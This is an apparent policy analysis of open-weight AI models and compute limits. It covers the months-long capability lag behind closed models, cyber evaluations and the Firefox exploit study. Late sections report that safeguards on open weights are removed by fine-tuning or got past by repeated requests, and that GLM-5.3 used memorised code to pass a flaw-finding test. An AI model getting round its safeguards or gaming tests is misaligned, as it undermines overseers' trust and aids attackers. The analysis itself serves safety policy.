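A size limit of two trillion parameters, as in China's draft, covers the two strongest models in the table. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models above this size by 20 October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. NVIDIA describes the last two as the same model. No model from DeepSeek, Xiaomi or Z.ai was that large, although ChinaTalk expects their next releases to be.

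Smaller models can come close to much larger ones, however. In August Alibaba published Qwen 3.8 27B. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model releases on his blog, notes that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about 60 times larger. A model with 27 billion parameters would have to be trained on 62 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion parameters that, by its developers' account, is the best or second-best open-weight model on most of their coding and agent benchmarks. It still trails clearly in advanced science.

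A size limit therefore works best against the models that uncontrolled users find hardest to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, whereas Willison considers 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a well-equipped laptop. Size also does not track the abilities that worry governments most. GLM-5.3 is below the size limit, yet it took full control of a program in 4% of attempts in an Anthropic test that Willison quotes. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

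The top-ten test avoids this problem because it looks at results, but it gives different answers for different lists. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, built on Kimi K3, in October. Willison reports that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do real users' tasks, it came 13th, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The same model passes or fails depending on which ranking officials choose. (With 2.8 trillion parameters, it would meet the Chinese draft's size test anyway.)

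Regulators also have to find the models that the measures cover. Alibaba did not disclose Qwen3.8-Max's training data or methods at release, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searches benchmark results for scores at least as high as those of older models known to be above that level. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it will also turn up efficient models that used far less compute. A regulator would still need the developer's records to confirm which models exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

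### How a fixed compute limit loses force

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose a capability first took *C* operations, the legal limit is *T*, and better methods divide the compute needed by *r* every year. After *t* years, the capability takes *C* / *r*^*t* operations. It becomes possible to build it without exceeding the limit after

*t* = ln(*C* / *T*) / ln(*r*) years

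For a capability that first took 10^27 FLOP, the formula gives these times:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit of 10^26 | Limit of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |

Making the limit ten times stricter doubles the time here, but it also brings many more harmless models under the law.

The rates in the table are assumptions, chosen to cover a plausible range. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. That rate is near the low end of the range, and would make the first figure in the table 30 months instead of 25. Moonshot is assessing its own product, and its claim compares two of its own models, so it leaves out whatever Moonshot gained by catching up with better methods used elsewhere.

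Epoch AI's figures suggest a much higher rate when one compares a follower with a leader. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026 with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 6.8 times less compute after eight and a half months, or a nearly 15-fold reduction a year. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and a twofold error would change the yearly rate a great deal. OpenAI may also have used its compute less efficiently than it could have. If DeepSeek trained on American models' answers, as the American agencies allege, part of the saving came from copying. But a release limit fails just as quickly whether the follower saved compute by research or by copying, so the higher rate may be more relevant.

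Comparing models from one company avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 and V3.2 of December 2025 used about the same compute, 4.0 and 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but V3.2 scores 4 points higher in Epoch AI's data. A limit just above the compute they used would have allowed this improvement, which took six months.

Scarce compute may encourage such progress. Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the company could not afford simply to use more compute and had to concentrate on basic research and efficiency. A legal limit would give developers the same reason to use compute more efficiently, so *r* might rise after the limit took effect.

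More efficient training methods also help the developers at the frontier. Suppose a closed developer trains with 10^27 FLOP while open developers may use only 10^26, and methods then become ten times more efficient. The open developers can now build what the closed developer had at the start, but the closed developer, still using ten times as much compute, can build what would previously have taken 10^28 FLOP. So a fixed limit can help keep open-weight models behind the frontier, but it cannot permanently keep any particular capability out of them.

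To do that, the government would have to lower the limit every year by the same factor. With a 6-fold annual gain, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The second figure is well below the compute OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, a model its advisers judged safe to publish. Long before then, the government would need to test what models can do.

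### How long developers wait before publishing

The lag is the smallest sum of catch-up time and waiting time for any developer, so it matters how much of each developer's sum is waiting. For the leading Chinese developers, the visible part of the wait, between announcing or releasing a model and publishing its weights, is very short. Willison's records show that Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published its weights on 16 June. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates the weights of Kimi K3 to 26 July, ten days after Moonshot announced the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro took twelve days. Qwen3.8-Max took at least 24 days, as Alibaba had introduced it by 20 July and published the weights on 13 August.

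A wait of ten days is short compared with the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a set of recent coding, research and office-work benchmarks. The open model Kimi K2.6 passed the closed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. These benchmarks are public, and the researchers still prefer a closed model for daily work even where an open one scores higher.

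Rules that prevent long waits would change almost nothing for these developers, because they hardly wait at all. Rules that impose a short wait may also add less delay than they seem to. If China's automatic licence takes ten working days, as its import licences usually do, a company could apply on the day it launches the API. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would then have come out two days later than they did.

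Waits can also change quickly without any new law. Alibaba, one of China's leading developers, kept Qwen3.7-Max closed in May, published Qwen3.8-Max in August, and by November had introduced another flagship without publishing it. Willison cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who suspects that President Xi's July speech in favour of open source influenced the decision to publish Qwen3.8-Max, but the evidence for this is thin.

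### Three ways to restrict releases

The table extends the earlier example of three Chinese developers that publish 6, 7 and 8 months after the frontier. In the table, the fastest American developer publishes 12 months after the frontier, the fastest developer in any other country publishes 20 months after it, and any developer that a measure restricts stops publishing.

| Who stops publishing | Who publishes first | Lag in months |
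|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Fastest Chinese developer | 6 |
| All American developers | Fastest Chinese developer | 6 |
| All Chinese developers | Fastest American developer | 12 |
| All Chinese and American developers | Fastest developer elsewhere | 20 |
| Everyone except the third Chinese developer | That developer | 8 |

### One country acts alone

An American restriction would have done little so far, because the first open-weight models at or near the level of GPT-5 came from Chinese developers. By Epoch AI's central scores, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was the first to reach that level, on 7 April 2026, eight months after GPT-5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 followed on 20 April, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came within 0.3 points on 24 April. The lag at this level would have been the same if all American developers had stopped publishing open weights, and 13 days longer if Z.ai had stopped. The scores are uncertain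 by about three points or more, so the order of the three could easily be different, but they were clearly close together.

If all the Chinese developers had stopped, the lag would have grown more, but it is hard to say by how much. The level of o1, from December 2024, is a useful test because American developers eventually published open models at that level too. By central scores, Alibaba's Qwen3 model matched o1 after seven months and Google's Gemma 4 after fifteen and a half, so the lag would have more than doubled without the Chinese models. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out after eight months and scores only about two points below o1, which is less than its margin of error. If it counts as a match, losing the Chinese models would have added only one month.

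American developers may have become stronger substitutes since then. Meta's Muse Spark, a closed model released in April 2026, scored about 154.6 on Epoch's index, a level the frontier had reached four months earlier with GPT-5.2 Pro. Lv reports that Meta said in August that it planned to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. If Meta catches up in four months and publishes soon afterwards, a Chinese restriction would hardly lengthen the lag. An American restriction would start to matter, because Meta might then have the shortest combined catch-up time and publication delay.

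American developers might also catch up more slowly without Chinese weights to build on. Thinking Machines, for instance, used Kimi K2.5 to produce some of the early training data for Inkling, Fortune reports. Companies might feel less pressure to publish their weights too. According to The Decoder, competition from successful open models led Baidu, whose chief executive had favoured closed models, to publish Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. If the Chinese models disappeared, some American companies could publish weights to win the customers who want them, while others could keep their models closed because they no longer needed to publish.

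### The United States and China act together

If the measures covered both countries' developers, the lag would depend on companies such as Mistral in France or on government projects elsewhere, such as South Korea's. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, that its developers built for the Korean government's "Sovereign AI" project. They planned for about 70 days of training on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.2 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so training at 40% of that speed would have used roughly 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training with 8-bit operations could have doubled that.

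By this rough estimate, the Korean project had about as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 in 2025, and about one-seventh as much as the largest Chinese runs. Under the efficiency formula, a developer with that much compute and equally good methods would match a Chinese model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 21 months if efficiency grew 3-fold a year, 13 months if it grew 6-fold, and between 8 and 9 months if it grew 16-fold. A joint restriction could therefore add between eight months and almost two years to the present lag of six or seven months, much more than either country could count on by acting alone.

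But it assumes that other countries do not buy more chips. To match the largest Chinese runs within the same 70 days, the Korean developers would need about 3,700 B200s instead of 512. A government worried about depending on foreign AI might well pay for them, particularly if the two largest suppliers of open weights had just stopped publishing. The United States could refuse to sell the chips, but the 2025 framework specifically kept trade open for South Korea and other partners. So an agreement between Washington and Beijing would last longer if it included the few other countries able to host such a project.

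### All but one comply

An agreement that nearly all developers join can still achieve little if one fast developer keeps publishing. In the table, when everyone except the third-fastest Chinese developer stops publishing, the lag grows by only two months. If the fastest developer is the one that refuses, the lag doesn't grow at all.

Many developers could keep publishing after others stop. The Stanford researchers cited by The Decoder list more than a dozen Chinese organisations that openly publish strong models, including Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and StepFun. Most are slower than Moonshot, but all would have more reason to publish once their rivals had stopped, because the last developer still publishing gets every customer who wants open weights, along with the publicity. Voluntary restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as more companies join.

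A government can solve this problem within its own borders by binding all its developers at once, as China's draft would, but nobody has the authority to do the same across countries.

### What coordination would take

Governments would first have to agree on what to restrict. They already share a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and ChinaTalk notes that China's Commerce Ministry said it had consulted international practice when it drafted its controls. But a treaty based on that threshold would still let developers publish every Chinese model in the table. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would cover the largest of them but miss strong smaller models. A joint test of dangerous capabilities would target the risk more directly, but it would be harder to negotiate because each side would have to show the other what it considers dangerous and how it tests for it.

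A ban on publishing weights is unusually easy to monitor, because a company that breaks it puts the weights on a public website. A compute limit is much harder to check, since that depends on private records. But observers would notice a breach of a publication ban only once people could download the weights. An agreement would therefore need to require notice before release, as the EU already does, so that the other side could object in time.

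The two countries would also give up different things. Chinese companies have used open weights to win customers abroad, while the leading American companies mostly sell closed models. If both stopped publishing, American companies would gain and Chinese companies would lose, so Beijing would want something in return. Access to advanced chips is the obvious candidate. But more chips would help Chinese developers catch up faster, which would undo part of the delay Washington gained from the longer wait.

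Beijing's position could change. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether Xi's commitment to open source will last, and describes scenarios ranging from letting developers release what they like to full nationalisation. If Beijing concluded for its own reasons that some weights were too dangerous to publish, it would need less persuading. The United States would also have to change course, since its recent rules have exempted open-weight models and many of its largest companies have asked it to avoid restrictions.

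### Whether binding a few developers would be enough

Supporters of a limit can reply that it doesn't need every developer to take part. Very few organisations can train a model near the frontier, so an agreement among perhaps ten companies would cover nearly all models that could introduce a new danger. Slower developers would catch up eventually, but the purpose of the limit is to delay the danger.

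Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. The open-weight models that reached GPT-5's level in April 2026 came from three companies. If those three had waited, the next to reach that level would probably have been another Chinese company or a large American one. A government could identify all of these companies in advance.

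The group will not stay small, though. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If the trend continues, it expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of developers will be lower, since one company can train several of these models, and the projection depends on spending continuing to rise. Efficiency gains also let developers with less compute reach the same level. An agreement among ten companies might cover nearly everyone who could build a given capability in its first year, but only a minority three years later.

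The reply is therefore strongest for a new capability that nobody has yet published. There, a limit on a few leading developers could add months of delay, provided it includes Chinese developers and is based on what their models can do rather than how much compute they used.

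## Whether a gap of some months protects anyone

A delay protects people only if they use it to prepare, or if being ahead is itself a defence. A constant lag keeps users of open-weight models behind the frontier indefinitely, but it doesn't keep any particular ability from them for good. If a closed model can break into a poorly defended hospital network in January and open-weight models are six months behind, an attacker with an open-weight model can do it in July. Better closed models will exist by then, but they help the hospital only if it has used them to find and repair its weaknesses.

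### The lag in cyber capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of the gap in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

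The lower figure comes from 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

The higher figure comes from *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must carry an attack through many dependent steps. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks, a larger gap than the headline range indicates.

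AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly stronger than they looked. Every closed model the open-weight models matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. The study could not show how long open models would take to repeat those jumps.

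In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August, was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. It based the estimate on a cyber version of its general index. This version combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. A third estimate, in agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, is that the earlier GLM-5 was behind by 5.7 months. All three estimates are around half a year, though they are based on different tests.

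Results for single skills vary more. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this test, an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview in less than five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, so an independent repeat would be useful.

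GLM-5.3 is weaker at whole attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents, and it completed three at least once. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. AISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag on single tasks than on long attacks.

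Some of these scores may overstate what a model can do with unfamiliar software. Irregular also hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model had used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so it is unclear whether this makes the measured lag too long or too short.

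### Biology

The comparisons for biology are much rougher. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in August 2025, a version that the company had altered to be as dangerous as possible did about as well in biology as o3, a closed model from four months earlier. Neither comparison tracks the lag over time, as AISI's work on cyber does.

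For written knowledge, the delay may already be over. Closed models first matched AISI's PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed that baseline by up to 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The altered gpt-oss beat OpenAI's own expert baseline on written questions in 2025. The tests differ, but uncontrolled users seem to have gained expert-level written answers within about a year. A gap can still delay help with practical laboratory work, where models are improving but the altered gpt-oss was weaker than the experts.

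### What six months means in task length

One way to express the value of a lag is to ask how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks a model can complete. If that length doubles every *D* months and open-weight models are *L* months behind, frontier models can complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(*L* / *D*)

AISI's trends report put the doubling time for cyber tasks at about eight months. According to the news site tokenfeed, AISI revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. The last row of the table assumes a slightly faster pace.

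| Doubling time | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

Suppose frontier models can manage a 20-hour attack. If the task length that models can manage doubles every 4 to 4.7 months, open-weight models can manage an attack of 7 to 8 hours with a six-month lag, and 2.5 to 3.4 hours with a twelve-month lag. If it doubles every eight months, they can manage about 12 hours with a six-month lag and 7 with a twelve-month lag. The same lag therefore puts open-weight models further behind in capability when progress is faster.

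But fast progress also lets uncontrolled users reach any given level of capability sooner. If the length of attack that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the frontier would go from 20 hours to 117 in a year, and open-weight models from about 8 hours to 49. Open-weight models would still be behind by a factor of 2.4, but they could complete attacks more than twice as long as the frontier could a year earlier. A network that was safe only because no model could finish a 20-hour attack would no longer be safe.

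Spending more can also make up for some of the lag. When researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex a budget of 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to agentlab-fun. That is a larger factor than a six-month lag produces in the table. If open-weight models respond in the same way, an attacker willing to use more tokens could do with an older model what others do with a frontier model and a smaller budget. Older models are also cheap to run. AISI calculated that a long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

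### One simulated attack, from April to July

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", can be used to track when closed models, and then open ones, reach a fixed level of capability. A model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten.

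In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same range. It finished one attempt in ten, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Moonshot published the weights a few days later. Less than four months after Mythos Preview first completed the attack, anyone with enough hardware could download and run a model capable of doing the same.

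The lag was longer when measured by average progress. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models at the time. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16. So Kimi K3 performed about as well as a closed model five months older, and its one complete run was unusually good.

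One success in ten is also weak evidence of the true rate, which could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But an attacker doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 10% chance, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, and would cost less than $500 at GLM-5.2's price. Repeated attempts on one company would probably alert its staff, so this calculation fits a criminal with many possible targets better than one who wants to break into a particular bank.

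The test range is easier to attack than most real networks. The testers started the model inside the network and made sure a path to the goal existed. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gives it access and tells it to. The gap no longer protects those companies from this kind of attack.

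Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It gained full control of the target program on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the most capable American models did so on 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters may be the reason. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, it would have obtained few about advanced attacks, because the filters block such questions. In that case, safeguards on closed models could make open models lag further in dangerous skills than in general ability. Any such effect was brief, since GLM-5.3 was writing complete exploits for the same 41 flaws about a month later.

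### Time to prepare

The main argument for preserving a gap is that it gives society an *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. AISI similarly describes the gap in cyber capability as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

That access determines how much of the buffer defenders can use. With a lag of six months, a security team that gets the new closed model on the first day has six months to find and repair flaws. A team that has to wait three months for approval has only three. Suppose, as in Commey's model, that a defender is equally likely to finish in any month, however long the work has already taken. If the work takes *R* months on average and the defender has *U* usable months, the chance of finishing in time is

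1 − e^(−*U* / *R*)

| Average time needed | 3 usable months | 6 usable months | 12 usable months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 6 months | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 18 months | 15% | 28% | 49% |

The times are illustrative, but they help show who gains from a longer lag. A browser maker that issues updates every few weeks hardly needs one. A hospital with old equipment gains from each extra month, though a year still gives it only an even chance of being protected in time. A vaccine that takes years to develop will almost certainly come too late, so in biology the lag is more useful for quicker measures, such as stricter screening of DNA orders.

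### How Firefox used its head start

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the clearest example of a defender using the gap. Its staff first searched the browser's code with Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws. Anthropic then gave them an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 fixed another 271. Both rounds of fixes came months before GLM-5.3 was released. Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that making flaws easier to find will favour defenders in the long run, because attackers have always benefited from flaws that nobody else had time to find.

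Other defenders also seem to have been active. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in publicly disclosed software flaws after Mythos Preview and treats it as a sign that AI is finding them at scale. But disclosure only helps people who install the fix, and until they do, attackers can also learn from it where to look.

In October, Epoch AI tested how well Firefox would withstand an attacker using GLM-5.3. It gave the model a version of the browser and the public code changes made since. Software companies often publish a fix in their code before they send the update to users, and the model's task was to use these fixes to find flaws still present in the version people were using.

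The open model GLM 5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attack could read files from a victim's computer once the victim visited a web page, with no further action needed. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian account of the study, each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop. Each also relied on a flaw that was not yet public, which the model found afresh every time. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it.

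Firefox, the browser that had probably gained the most from early access, was still vulnerable some six months later. The unpublished flaw had either survived Mozilla's search or entered the code afterwards. Mozilla's work was still worthwhile, because removing 271 flaws left attackers fewer to combine. But once an uncontrolled user has a model this capable, a lag of several months behind the frontier no longer matters. Protection then depends on whether an update reaches users before an attacker completes a day or two of computing. Epoch therefore advises software companies to shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it, and not to repair several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

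The same model failed against Chrome, although Epoch spent about $100,000 trying. This suggests that differences between defenders can matter more than a few months' difference between models, though it doesn't prove that Chrome is safe from better models. Chrome users still need to install updates, because models can exploit flaws that are already known. Anthropic had GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, combine two such flaws into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40.

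Governments appear to have used the gap less well. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry over how to measure the risk slowed preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

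### When the defender needs the open model

A longer gap would also leave defenders with weaker open-weight models, as the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates. When closed models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, the company's staff turned to GLM-5.2, whose weights were about a month old. If open-weight models had been a year behind, the best one available would have been about as good as the frontier of July 2025. That might have been enough, because reading a record of an attack is probably easier than carrying one out, but the staff would have had a weaker tool against equally strong attackers.

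SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or sensitive biology tasks it was given, and The Next Web presents this as evidence of how far open models trail on safety. The lack of refusals that worries safety researchers also made the model useful to Hugging Face, because a model that refused attackers more reliably might also have refused Hugging Face's requests.

The case also suggests that the measured gaps may overstate defenders' lead. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers use these models with the safeguards on. For work that resembles an attack, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable, a defender may therefore get less help from the best closed model than an attacker gets from GLM-5.3, even though the closed model is months ahead.

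Giving verified security teams a less restricted version of a model would restore the lead only if they were approved before an intrusion, because a team under attack cannot wait for approval. Large companies will find it easier to arrange advance approval than a small hospital, which may not learn that it needs such access until a model refuses to help.

### Safeguards that last

People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. If developers could make safeguards that still worked after the weights were published, they could give ordinary users capable open-weight models without giving attackers the same help, and the length of the gap would matter less.

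Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably prevent misuse. AISI calls such training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights, and found that repeating a request a few times got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals without any change to the model. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yet the official version refused none of the tasks that Irregular set, and Anthropic weakened its refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities.

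Z.ai also put a safeguard in the licence. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, some companies with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before they use GLM-5.3 commercially. This may make large hosting companies more careful, but it has no effect on a criminal with a copy of the weights.

Leaving the relevant material out of the training data is more durable, because an attacker then has to teach the model the skill. This should work better in biology, where a developer can leave out specialist texts on dangerous viruses without losing much that most customers want. It is harder in cybersecurity, because a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what it needs to attack software.

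Even leaving a skill out of a model would not protect people permanently. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety, though it expects a combination of methods to reduce the risk. If a capable team needs three months to restore the missing skill, the lag for that skill rises from six months to nine, and people without such a team have to wait until someone publishes the altered model.
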